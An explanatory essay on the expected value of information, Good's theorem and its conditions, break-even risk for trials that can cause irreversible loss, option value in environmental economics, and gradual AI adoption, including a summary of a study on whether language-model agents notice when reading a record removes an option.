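# Why the expected value of information breaks down when a trial risks irreversible harm

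## What is the expected value of information, and why is it normally never negative?

The expected value of information is the result a decision maker can expect when choosing after an observation, minus the result they can expect when choosing without it. Decision theorists, economists and engineers use it to judge whether a test is worth running. A firm can use it to decide how much to pay for a market survey, or a hospital to decide whether to order a scan. For an observation that costs nothing, the expected value normally cannot be negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that shows why. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. One is that observing must not change the things that matter to the choice, so the theorem does not cover a test that may kill the patient or wreck the factory.

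A *trial* is an action taken in the real world at least partly to learn from its outcome. For example, a commuter might drive a new route to work to see whether it is faster. A *cheaper source* is evidence that the decision maker can get without the trial's risk, such as a simulation, existing data or an answer from someone who knows. The commuter could ask a colleague who drives that road every day. An *unrecoverable loss*, which many authors call a catastrophe, is a harm that no later action can undo or make up for, such as dying from a wild mushroom eaten to find out whether it is edible.

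### A method worth +100 or −100

Suppose a company has a new production method, which it thinks is equally likely to be good, and worth +100, or bad, and worth −100. It can adopt the method or abandon it, and abandoning it is worth 0 because nothing changes. Before it chooses, it can simulate the method on a computer or try it in the factory. Assume for now that the factory trial does no damage and reveals for certain whether the method is good.

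Without any information, the company's expected payoff from adopting the method is half of +100 plus half of −100, which is 0. Abandoning it also gives 0, so the best the company can expect is 0.

With the harmless trial, the company adopts the method if it is good and abandons it if it is bad. Half the time the company gets 100 and half the time 0, so it can expect 50. Without the trial it can expect 0, so the trial is worth 50 − 0 = 50. This is the expected value of perfect information, the expected gain from an observation that settles the question completely.

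A simulation that is right 80% of the time is less useful but still valuable. It comes out favourable half the time, and a favourable result raises the chance that the method is good from 50% to 80%. Adopting the method is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. After an unfavourable result, adopting would be worth −60, so the company abandons the method and gets 0. The simulation is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30.

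The general formula does the same sums for any number of acts and results:

EVI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here the eₖ are the possible results of the observation, P(eₖ) is the probability of each, and a ranges over the available acts. EU(a) is the expected utility of an act, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. EU(a | eₖ) is the same average after the decision maker has taken result eₖ into account. The first term is the expected utility of deciding after the observation, and the second is the expected utility of deciding without it. If the information is perfect, each result leaves only one possible state of the world, while imperfect information, such as the simulation, leaves some doubt after every result.

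In this example, a simulation that is right with probability q, where q is at least one half, is worth 100q − 50, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 1 to its value. At 50% it is worth nothing, because it is no better than a coin toss. A simulation that is right only 20% of the time is worth 30, the same as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the company knows how inaccurate it is, because the company can do the opposite of what the result suggests.

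Even accurate information is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Suppose the company had been 90% sure from the start that the method was good. Adopting it without the simulation would then be worth 80. After an unfavourable result from the 80% simulation, the method would still have about a 69% chance of being good, so the company would adopt it anyway. Because the company would adopt the method after either result, the simulation is worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as before and would shift the company's opinion quite a lot.

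The measure took its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. David Blackwell's "Comparison of Experiments" (1951) is the standard reference in economics, as Pettigrew (2024) notes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analyzed the value of sampling information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard brought the idea to engineering in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

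Howard complained that Claude Shannon's theory of information measures the information in a message from probabilities alone. By that measure, news of a financial disaster and news of an unusual dinner carry the same amount of information if the events are equally unlikely, which doesn't help anyone decide how much to pay for the news. Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee, and worked out the highest fee worth paying.

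His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low to be profitable. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though its range is only twice as wide, because it is much more useful for choosing a bid.

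Learning both together would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. For the production method, the simulation alone is worth 30 and the harmless trial alone is worth 50, but the two together are worth only 50, because the simulation adds no information after the trial.

The clairvoyant's fee is a useful upper limit, because no survey, experiment or expert can be worth more than perfect information on the same question. In his MIT lecture slides *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, De Neufville distinguishes this limit (EVPI) from the value of an actual test (EVSI). He treats the test as an extra stage that planners can insert before a major commitment. In the production method example, a price of 60 is too high for any study, however good it is.

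### Good's theorem

All the values so far have been zero or more, but that doesn't show they always will be. Evidence can mislead, and a company that acts on a false alarm may end up worse off than one that never looked.

Good came to the question through a puzzle about probability raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor is thinking about a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different one given that fact and many others about the race. Ayer was challenging the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so why should the bettor prefer the one based on more evidence? Good answered in a three-page note that a bettor who gathers the extra evidence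 for free and then chooses has at least as high an expected utility as one who chooses straight away.

Good was not the first to prove the theorem. Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note from the 1920s. The logician Janina Hosiasson, Torsell's main subject, published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954. The theorem is named after Good mostly because philosophers read his note.

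The proof is short. Write a* for the act that looks best before the observation.

1. Whatever result eₖ comes in, the decision maker can still choose a*.
2. The best act after eₖ must therefore be at least as good, given eₖ, as a* is: maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ EU(a* | eₖ).
3. This holds for every possible result. Multiply both sides by P(eₖ) and add up over all results, and the inequality survives: Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(a* | eₖ).
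4. The right-hand side is just EU(a*), since averaging an act's expected utility over all the results gives back its expected utility now. The left-hand side is the value of looking first. So the value of looking first is at least EU(a*), and the expected value of information is at least zero.

A decision maker who can look for free can also ignore what they see and act as they would have anyway, so the chance to look can only add to their options. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants the highest total income after tax. If it can set a different tax regime in each of the fifty American states, it will do at least as well as if it had to choose one regime for the whole country, because it could set the same one everywhere. The states correspond to the possible results of looking, and the tax regimes to the acts.

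The gain is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of a result that would stop a* from being a best choice. This is why the 80% simulation was worth 30 to an undecided company and nothing to one that was 90% sure.

Good's result is about averages, and an example from Pettigrew shows how true evidence can still leave someone worse off on a given day. It is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so staying in is better. Suppose someone learns, correctly, that it is not raining. The expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. The evidence was still worth having in advance. Two times in three they would learn that it is dry and expect 10, and one time in three they would learn that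 it is raining, stay in and get 8. The average is about 9.3, compared with 8 without the evidence.

The company can also end up worse off for running the simulation. One time in ten, the simulation favours a bad method, and the company adopts it and loses 100 that it would have kept by abandoning the method without a simulation. The gains from the four times in ten when it correctly adopts a good method more than make up for this, as long as the company survives the loss.

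### What the theorem needs

The observation has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude every cost, including time and lost opportunities as well as money. This is the easiest condition to relax, because any cost can be subtracted from the value of the information. If the simulation costs 10, its net value is 20, and if it costs 35, the company should not run it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian lore that a rational agent never turns down free information, and that every apparent exception hides some cost of learning.

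The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Steps 2 to 4 compare acts only by their probability-weighted averages, and Ahmed and Salow point out that an agent who also gives weight to the spread of outcomes may have reason to refuse free evidence.

The agent must also update by Bayes' rule, so that its new probability for any claim after learning eₖ is its old probability for that claim given eₖ. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the agent must be certain in advance that it will update this way and then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he would do well not to look at the result.

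Step 4 also requires that exactly one of the possible results be true. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer who glances at it can narrow the direction only to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The observer will then pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and will lose. If the hand is at an even number, the observer bets on odd and loses again. Someone who knows all this in advance should not look. Philosophers dispute whether real perception ever works like that, and the problem hardly affects a factory test with a clear pass or fail.

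All the options must also remain open after the observation. The first step of the proof depends on this, since a* must still be available. A buyer who orders a survey of a house may find that someone else has bought it in the meantime, and then even an accurate survey can't help the buyer decide whether to buy it. Skyrms gives another example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. He lights it to check that it is dry, so they can't use it when the time comes.

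Lighting the match also breaks the remaining condition, which matters most for dangerous trials, because it changes the match itself. Ahmed and Salow require that making the observation not "affect any event on which the success of any available act depends". The observation may still change the agent's *beliefs* about those events, which is its purpose. A weather forecast, for example, changes what people believe about the rain without affecting the rain.

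Sometimes the knowledge itself is harmful. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can look up the villain first. The lookup is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel, so the reader will end up with the biography, which they like less than an unspoiled crime novel. Good's theorem, as he proved it, doesn't apply to this case, though one could argue that the lookup isn't really free because it ruins the suspense.

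Suppose that trying the new method in the factory could cause an unrecoverable loss by burning the factory down. Abandoning the method was worth 0 because the company could then go on as before, which it could not do after a fire. The company can ignore what the trial taught it, but it cannot ignore the fire, so the guarantee in the first step of the proof no longer holds. The figure of 50 for the trial assumed that the trial was harmless. If a fire is possible, the true value is lower. It is negative if the fire is likely enough that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, and it may be far below zero if the loss would be severe. The simulation is still worth 30 because running it cannot burn down the factory.

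## What changes when the trial itself can do permanent harm?

Suppose the factory trial has a probability p of starting a fire that destroys the factory. The fire would be an unrecoverable loss of size L, relative to the 0 that the company gets by abandoning the method. If there is no fire, the trial still reveals whether the method is worth +100 or −100. For simplicity, assume that only the trial can start a fire, because it pushes the equipment much harder than normal production would. Assume also, for now, that a fire is equally likely whether the method is good or bad.

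### The break-even probability

With probability 1 − p nothing burns, and the company can expect 50, as it could from the harmless trial. With probability p it loses L. The trial is therefore worth:

(1 − p) · 50 − p · L

The break-even probability is the value of p at which this comes to zero. Solving 50 − 50p − pL = 0 for p gives:

p = 50 / (50 + L)

Suppose the factory, together with everything the company would have earned from it, is worth 1,000,000. The break-even probability is then about 1 in 20,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is 20 times higher, and at that risk the trial is worth about −950.

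A trial that is better than doing nothing may still be a worse choice than the simulation, which is worth 30 and can't start a fire. The trial has to be worth more than 30, so p must be below 20/(50 + L), or about 2 in 100,000. At a risk of 3 in 100,000, the trial is worth about 20. A company that compared it only with doing nothing would run it and end up 10 worse off on average than with the simulation. Running both doesn't help here, because the simulation already provides 30 of the 50 and the trial can add at most 20.

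| Size of the loss L | Break-even against doing nothing | Break-even against the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2 million | about 1 in 5 million |

For large losses the break-even probability is almost exactly 50 divided by L, so if L is wrong by some factor, the acceptable risk is wrong by about the same factor. If the company counted only the 10,000 it paid for the building and left out the years of lost production, it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 200, which is 100 times too high.

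### Information that comes too late

The trial is worth 50(1 − p) − pL, which is the value of the information times the chance that the factory survives, minus the expected harm. The simpler formula 50 − pL is wrong because it counts the full value of the information even if the factory burns down. The company may still learn that the method was good, but it no longer has a factory to use it in. The difference is tiny when a fire is very unlikely, but at a risk of 20% the information is worth 40 instead of 50. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a similar point about public policy, arguing that a society that waits for evidence of ruin before it acts will get the evidence too late to avoid the ruin.

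In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a planning program that steers simulated robots. An observation improves a plan only if it comes before the irreversible outcome and changes what the robot should do next. In one of their examples, the direct path to a goal takes 10 time steps but crosses thin ice. Half the time the robot falls through and is stuck for the whole 50-step episode, so the direct path takes 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A robot that crosses the ice will find out whether it holds, but the discovery is worthless, because a robot that has fallen in can't act on it and one that hasn't would have kept going anyway.

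In another example, the robot has to choose between two doors, one of which is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, because a wrong guess adds 8 steps. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds only 2, so the robot takes 12 steps if it checks first. Checking is useful because the robot does it while both doors are still available.

### When the harm depends on the answer

So far we have assumed that a fire is equally likely with a good method and a bad one. It may be more realistic to assume that only a bad method can start a fire. The company would have abandoned a bad method and got 0, so a fire doesn't also deprive it of a profitable method. The trial is then worth exactly 50 − pL, and the break-even probability is 50/L. If only a good method could start a fire, perhaps because it runs hotter, each fire would also destroy a gain of 100, and the break-even probability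 would be 50/(100 + L).

With L at 1,000,000, the break-even probability is about 5 in 100,000 in all three cases. With L at 100, it is 50% if only bad methods burn, 33% if both kinds do, and 25% if only good ones do. The company therefore can't score the information and the harm separately and subtract one from the other, because the right answer depends on which kind of method burns. It has to work out its payoff in each possible case (good or bad method, fire or no fire) and then take the average.

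The connection also affects the order in which the company should run the simulation and the trial. Suppose again that only a bad method can start a fire, that it does so 5 times in 100,000, and that L is 1,000,000. Half of all methods are bad, so the overall risk is 2.5 in 100,000 and the trial alone is worth 25. The simulation alone is worth 30. After a favourable simulation, the method has only a 20% chance of being bad, so the risk of fire falls to 1 in 100,000, which costs 10 on average. The trial adds 20, so it is worth running. After an unfavourable simulation, the risk is 4 in 100,000 and costs 40, so the company should abandon the method without running the trial. Simulating first, and running the trial only if the result is favourable, is worth 35, which is more than either one alone.

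A trial can also be most informative exactly where it is most harmful. Suppose the company can't measure the quality of the method during the trial, and can learn only from whether there is a fire. Let r be the chance that a bad method starts one. If r is 1, the trial settles the question completely, since a fire means a bad method and no fire means a good one. If r is 0, the company learns nothing. In general the information is worth 50r, and the expected harm is rL/2, so the trial is worth:

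50r − rL/2

This is positive only if L is less than 100, whatever the value of r. A fire saves the company from losing 100 by adopting a bad method, but causes a loss of L. Making the trial safer doesn't change this condition, because a smaller chance of fire makes the trial less informative in the same proportion. Eating a wild mushroom to find out whether it is deadly is a trial of this kind. Someone who ranked trials by how much they reduce uncertainty would choose the one with r equal to 1, which is the most dangerous.

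### Small risks taken many times

A company that tries one new method will probably want to try others. If each trial has an independent probability p of burning down the factory, the chance that the factory survives n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trial, the factory has a 99.9% chance of surviving one trial, but that chance falls to about 50% after 693 trials, 37% after 1,000, and below 1% after 5,000.

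Taleb and colleagues argue that "one-off" risks of ruin are deceptive, because someone who thinks it reasonable to take a small risk once will find it equally reasonable to take it again. If they keep taking it, they will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the risk never shrinks and the trials never stop. If the first trial has a 1 in 1,000 risk and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the total risk stays below 2 in 1,000, however many trials there are. The risks may also not be independent. The 1 in 1,000 might reflect doubt about a single fact, such as whether there is a gas leak under the factory that any trial would ignite. Before the first trial, the factory would then have a 99.9% chance of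 surviving all 1,000, because surviving one would rule out the leak.

Even where the risk stays constant, the break-even calculation works if the company uses the right value for L. If L is 1,000,000, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too high even for the first trial. If L is only 10,000, each trial is worth about 40 on its own, and the company might plan 1,000 of them. But a fire in the first trial would also cost it about 25,000 in expected gains from the later trials. Counting that loss reduces the value of the first trial from 40 to about 15. This is still positive, so the company should go ahead, even though it has a 63% chance of losing the factory at some point. If its managers find that plan absurd, they probably value the factory at more than 10,000.

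### Does an average mean anything to someone with only one factory?

At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the trial has an expected value of about 40, but the company will get 100, 0 or −1,000,000. An insurer covering tens of millions of such factories could treat 40 as a good forecast of its result per factory, because the losses from the few fires would be spread over all of them. A company with a single factory would bear the whole loss itself.

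Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, turn this worry into an argument against judging gambles by expected wealth. In their example, a player's money grows by 50% each time a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% each time it lands tails. The average over all possible runs grows by 5% per toss, so a player who starts with $1 has an expected $131 after 100 tosses. But one head and one tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player, with 50 of each, has about half a cent left. A few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the average. Peters and Gell-Mann propose judging a gamble by how fast it makes a person's wealth grow over time. They also object to treating gambles as isolated events: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again."

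Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is meant as a way to choose between uncertain prospects, not as a forecast of what someone will get, and that it applies just as well to a single decision by one person. The classic arguments for it, by Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, start from conditions that consistent preferences should meet and don't use averages over people or time. Utility also need not be proportional to money. If it grows with the logarithm of wealth, for example, a player who maximises expected utility will refuse the coin toss too.

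Their reply includes a problem for the growth rate itself. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. In process A, every round divides their wealth by 1,000, so they end up with less than a cent. In process B, every round multiplies their wealth by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it wipes out nearly everything. More than 99.9% of the people who choose B will end up with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because a near-total loss lowers the average so much that even a tiny chance of one outweighs the likely gains. Peters and Gell-Mann themselves say that their method gives little insight into gambles that happen only once, and a trial that ends the company may be close to one.

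The reply is right about the factory, provided that L includes everything the company would lose.

The company can check its figure for L by working backwards through the break-even formula. If its managers would refuse a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing the factory for a gain of 50, they value the factory at more than 1,000,000, and they should raise L until the formula matches their judgement.

An agent with no special dislike of risk will still avoid ruin if it counts the future it would lose. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, calculated the best strategy for an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe step and a gamble, and can never recover if its score falls to zero. In one version, the safe step always adds 1 point, and the gamble adds 24 points 65% of the time and loses 30 points otherwise. The gamble gains about 5 points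 on average, but the agent should still play safe in the 30 positions nearest to zero, where one loss could ruin it permanently. It should gamble when it is further from zero.

Counting the future doesn't always favour caution, though. Chen also looked at 69 versions in which both choices lose points on average, so ruin is eventually certain. In all of them, the agent should gamble when it is closest to zero, even though the safe step loses less on average. Similarly, a company about to go bankrupt has little future to lose. Its L is small, so a trial that would be reckless for a healthy company may be worth running, at least if a fire would harm nobody else.

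Averaging possible outcomes before evaluating them can still hide the risk of ruin. Chowdhury and colleagues show that a common kind of planning program predicts the average outcome and evaluates only that prediction. For the robot on the ice, the prediction lies somewhere between crossing safely and falling in, so the program never evaluates a fall and sends the robot across. Their own program samples eight possible futures, calculates how long each would take to reach the goal, and averages those times. It takes the detour without any extra setting for caution.

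### Do language-model agents notice the difference?

An observation can remove an option without causing a disaster, as when Costello lit the match. Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. This matters for them because they often gather information before they act.

Language models can struggle to account even for the ordinary drawbacks of gathering information. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could check boxes before choosing one, but each check reduced the value of the prize. It followed the best strategy in 23% of cases, and in 94% when they also told it how likely each box was to contain the prize. In a programming task, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning always tested its assumptions about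 a file before running its code, however much the tests reduced its reward. In both tasks, checking could make success less valuable but could not make it impossible.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested the case where looking does remove an option. The experiment, from November 2026, used 60 short text puzzles about time travel, so it measured whether agents notice lost options, not how they handle physical danger. In each puzzle, the agent can read some records and then travel back once to change the past, but it can't change anything it has read about.

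In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that it forgets to load onto its van 7 times in 10. An agent can go back and load the head itself, and it also needs to read a notice to find out which gate the troupe should go to. If it does only these two things, it is certain to succeed. But it can also look at a photo taken after the van left. If the photo shows the head still in the hall, the agent can no longer load it, so looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

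Half of the 60 puzzles contained a trap record like this photo. Zhang ran five models on them, with and without a one-sentence reminder that reading a record can make some changes impossible. The reminder appeared either once in the rules or under every record. The best possible strategy never reads the trap and succeeds 91% of the time.

| Model | Read the trap: no reminder | Reminder in the rules | Reminder under every record | Success: no reminder | Success: reminder under every record |
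|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 76% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 45% | 47% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, so the puzzles weren't too hard for them. They also seem to have understood the rule. After a trap record had blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it, and when Sonnet did, it nearly always predicted that the attempt would fail. They made their mistake earlier, when they decided to read the record. In one puzzle, Haiku correctly calculated that acting at once would succeed 60% of the time and noted that an unfavourable record would make success impossible. It read the record anyway, which cut its chance of success to 30%.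 It treated the record purely as a source of information, much like a company that values a dangerous trial at 50.

The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet read the trap 77% of the time instead of 56%, while Luna's rate fell from 39% to 25%. The puzzles also openly state the consequences of looking, which is rare in real situations.

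The reminder appeared under every record, harmless or not, without identifying the dangerous ones. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, it worked about as well as notes specifying what each record would block. The three models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of cases, so the reminder didn't just make them read less. Zhang suggests, without having tested it, that a warning may work better in the description of each tool than once in an agent's general instructions.

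## What is it worth to keep a decision reversible?

A fire would destroy the company's factory and take away every later choice about it. In the 1970s, economists began to work out what such choices are worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), and Claude Henry, in "Investment Decisions under Uncertainty" (1974), studied projects that nobody can undo, such as clearing a forest. They showed that waiting can be right even when going ahead has a positive expected value.

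### Clearing a forest now or next year

Suppose a landowner could clear a forest to make a farm. The first year's harvest would bring in 2. After that, the farm will be worth either 30 more than the forest or 20 less, with equal chance, depending on how much the forest protects the valley from floods. The landowner will learn which from a study that comes out next year. The landowner can clear the forest this year or next, but can't bring it back.

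Clearing now is worth 2 + 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 7, and keeping the forest forever is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours clearing. But the landowner could also wait for the study and clear only if the farm is better, which is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. Waiting gives up the first harvest of 2 but avoids a 50% chance of losing 20, so it is worth 8 more than clearing now.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a general version with two periods. The first choice, x₁, is 1 for clearing and 0 for keeping the forest, and x₂ is the same choice a period later. If x₁ is 1, then x₂ must be 1 too, which is what makes clearing irreversible. The landowner learns the unknown fact θ (here, the flood protection) between the two periods. The payoffs are u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second. Writing E for the expected value, clearing now is worth:

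V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] = 7

The value of keeping the forest for now depends on what the landowner will be able to do later:

- If the choice is now or never, it is Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] = 0.
- If the landowner can postpone the choice but will learn nothing, it is Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] = 5.
- If the landowner can postpone and will learn θ before choosing, it is Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] = 15.

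Each maximum is taken over x₂. As in the formula for the expected value of information, only a landowner who learns θ can choose the act to suit its value.

Economists have built several measures out of these values:

| Measure | Definition | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | 7 |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | 10 |
| Simple option value (SOV) | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | 5 |
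| Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) | max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)} | 8 |

The net present value is the result of the ordinary calculation. The quasi-option value is the expected value of information for someone who will wait anyway, so by Good's theorem it can't be negative. The simple option value is the value of being able to clear the land next year even if no study ever comes out. The remaining measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investments, is how much the landowner gains from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never.

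Traeger proves that clearing now is best only if NPV is greater than the sum of QOV and SOV, which is 15 here. Comparing NPV with QOV alone is an easy mistake that can lead the landowner to clear too soon. If the first harvest were worth 7 instead of 2, NPV would be 12, above the QOV of 10, but waiting would still be better by 3. If the harvest were worth 12, the landowner should clear at once, and DPOV would be 0. QOV would still be 10, because it measures what the study would be worth to someone who waited, whether or not they should.

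QOV and DPOV are different measures, but even specialists have confused them. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were equivalent. His proof cancels terms as though the landowner would wait even without the prospect of learning. In the forest example, a landowner who expected to learn nothing would clear now and get 7 rather than wait and get 5. Mensink and Requate pointed out the difference in 2005, and Traeger worked out the exact relation between the two measures.

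### Why nobody needs to add a bonus for caution

All of these measures come from expected values, without assuming risk aversion. An older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, does depend on risk aversion, as *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) explains. The ordinary calculation went wrong because it left out the option to wait. A landowner who lists "wait for the study" alongside "clear now" and "never clear" will find that waiting is worth 15, and doesn't need to add anything for flexibility. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise warns against treating QOV as one more benefit of the forest. Adding 10 to the 15 would count the study twice.

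The same method can be used to value reversibility. Suppose the landowner could fully restore the forest for 5 if clearing it proved to be a mistake. Clearing now would then be worth 2 + 15 − 2.5 = 14.5 instead of 7, so the ability to undo the mistake would be worth 7.5 to someone who cleared now. Waiting would be worth only 0.5 more than clearing now. Real cases often fall between full restoration and none. The OECD notes that a replanted forest may look just like the one it replaced but have different ecological features.

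There are few estimates of how much reversibility is worth in practice, and they disagree. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

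For the company with the new production method, the simulation serves the same purpose as the landowner's study, so it can be worth waiting for. If no such evidence is coming, postponing the trial by a year only leaves the company with the same choice a year later.

### When the only way to learn is to act

Suppose nobody is studying the floods, so the landowner can learn about them only by clearing some of the forest and watching the river. This reverses the case for waiting, as several economists noticed in the 1980s (recounted in Attanasi and Montesano, 2010, *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*). Miller and Lad (1984) and Freeman (1984) showed that if information comes only from development, it is best to develop at least a little.

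Freeman assumed that clearing any amount, however small, settles the question. Say the landowner clears 1% of the forest, and that gains and losses are proportional to the area. The small harvest brings in 0.02. Half the time the farm is better, so the landowner clears the rest and gets 30. Otherwise they stop, having lost 0.2 (1% of 20). The trial is worth 0.02 + 15 − 0.1 = 14.92, almost as much as the free study. Fisher and Hanemann (1987) pointed out that, on Freeman's assumption, the best choice is always to clear either everything or the smallest amount possible.

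This is the best argument for small trials, and people use a version of it whenever they try a drug on a few patients or a new seed in one field. But a tiny trial rarely reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano point out that felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and that an oil company learns more the deeper it drills. In their model, the chance of learning grows with the area cleared. If that chance equals the share of the forest cleared, clearing 1% is worth only about 5.1, and the best choice is to clear 60%, which is worth 8.6.

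Attanasi and Montesano then consider a landowner who might learn either from a study or by clearing forest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the study will come out next year whatever the landowner does, and that clearing raises the chance of learning in proportion to the area cleared, up to 100% if the landowner clears it all. The *testing value*, as they call it, is the extra value of being able to learn by clearing. The *waiting value* is what the chance of a study adds for someone who can't learn by clearing.

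One might expect the chance to learn by clearing to make the landowner clear more. Sometimes it does, but with a larger first harvest it has the opposite effect:

| First harvest if the landowner clears everything | Best share to clear now, if only a study can reveal the answer | Best share to clear now, if clearing can reveal it too | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 0.8 |

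With a harvest of 6, leaving the land idle for a study that may never appear gives up too much, so a landowner who can't learn by clearing clears everything. One who can learn by clearing has a reason to stop partway, because the evidence is useful only if there is still some forest left to save. They clear 60%, which gives them an 80% chance of knowing next year whether the forest is the better choice. If it is, they keep the remaining 40%. Attanasi and Montesano conclude that ignoring the testing value can lead planners to destroy too much.

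### Slow or fast adoption of AI

There is a similar disagreement about how quickly society should adopt artificial intelligence. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. The paper gives the example of schools that can't stop using language models even after learning that the models harm students. Evidence about whether the technology is harmful arrives over time, regardless of how many sectors have switched. If the planner starts with a 10% probability that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology would cause its disaster at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without a disaster lower the probability to about 4%.

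In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even a risk-neutral planner should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. This is partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

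Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that evidence arrives with time alone, which he calls "lab learning". He argues that laboratory research can miss harms that appear only when many people change their behaviour. In his model, society discovers harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Learning is therefore a reason to adopt faster if society can reverse the adoption. If it can't, planners who would otherwise adopt everywhere should hold back, while some who would otherwise not adopt at all should adopt a little. The landowner's choices in the table follow the same pattern.

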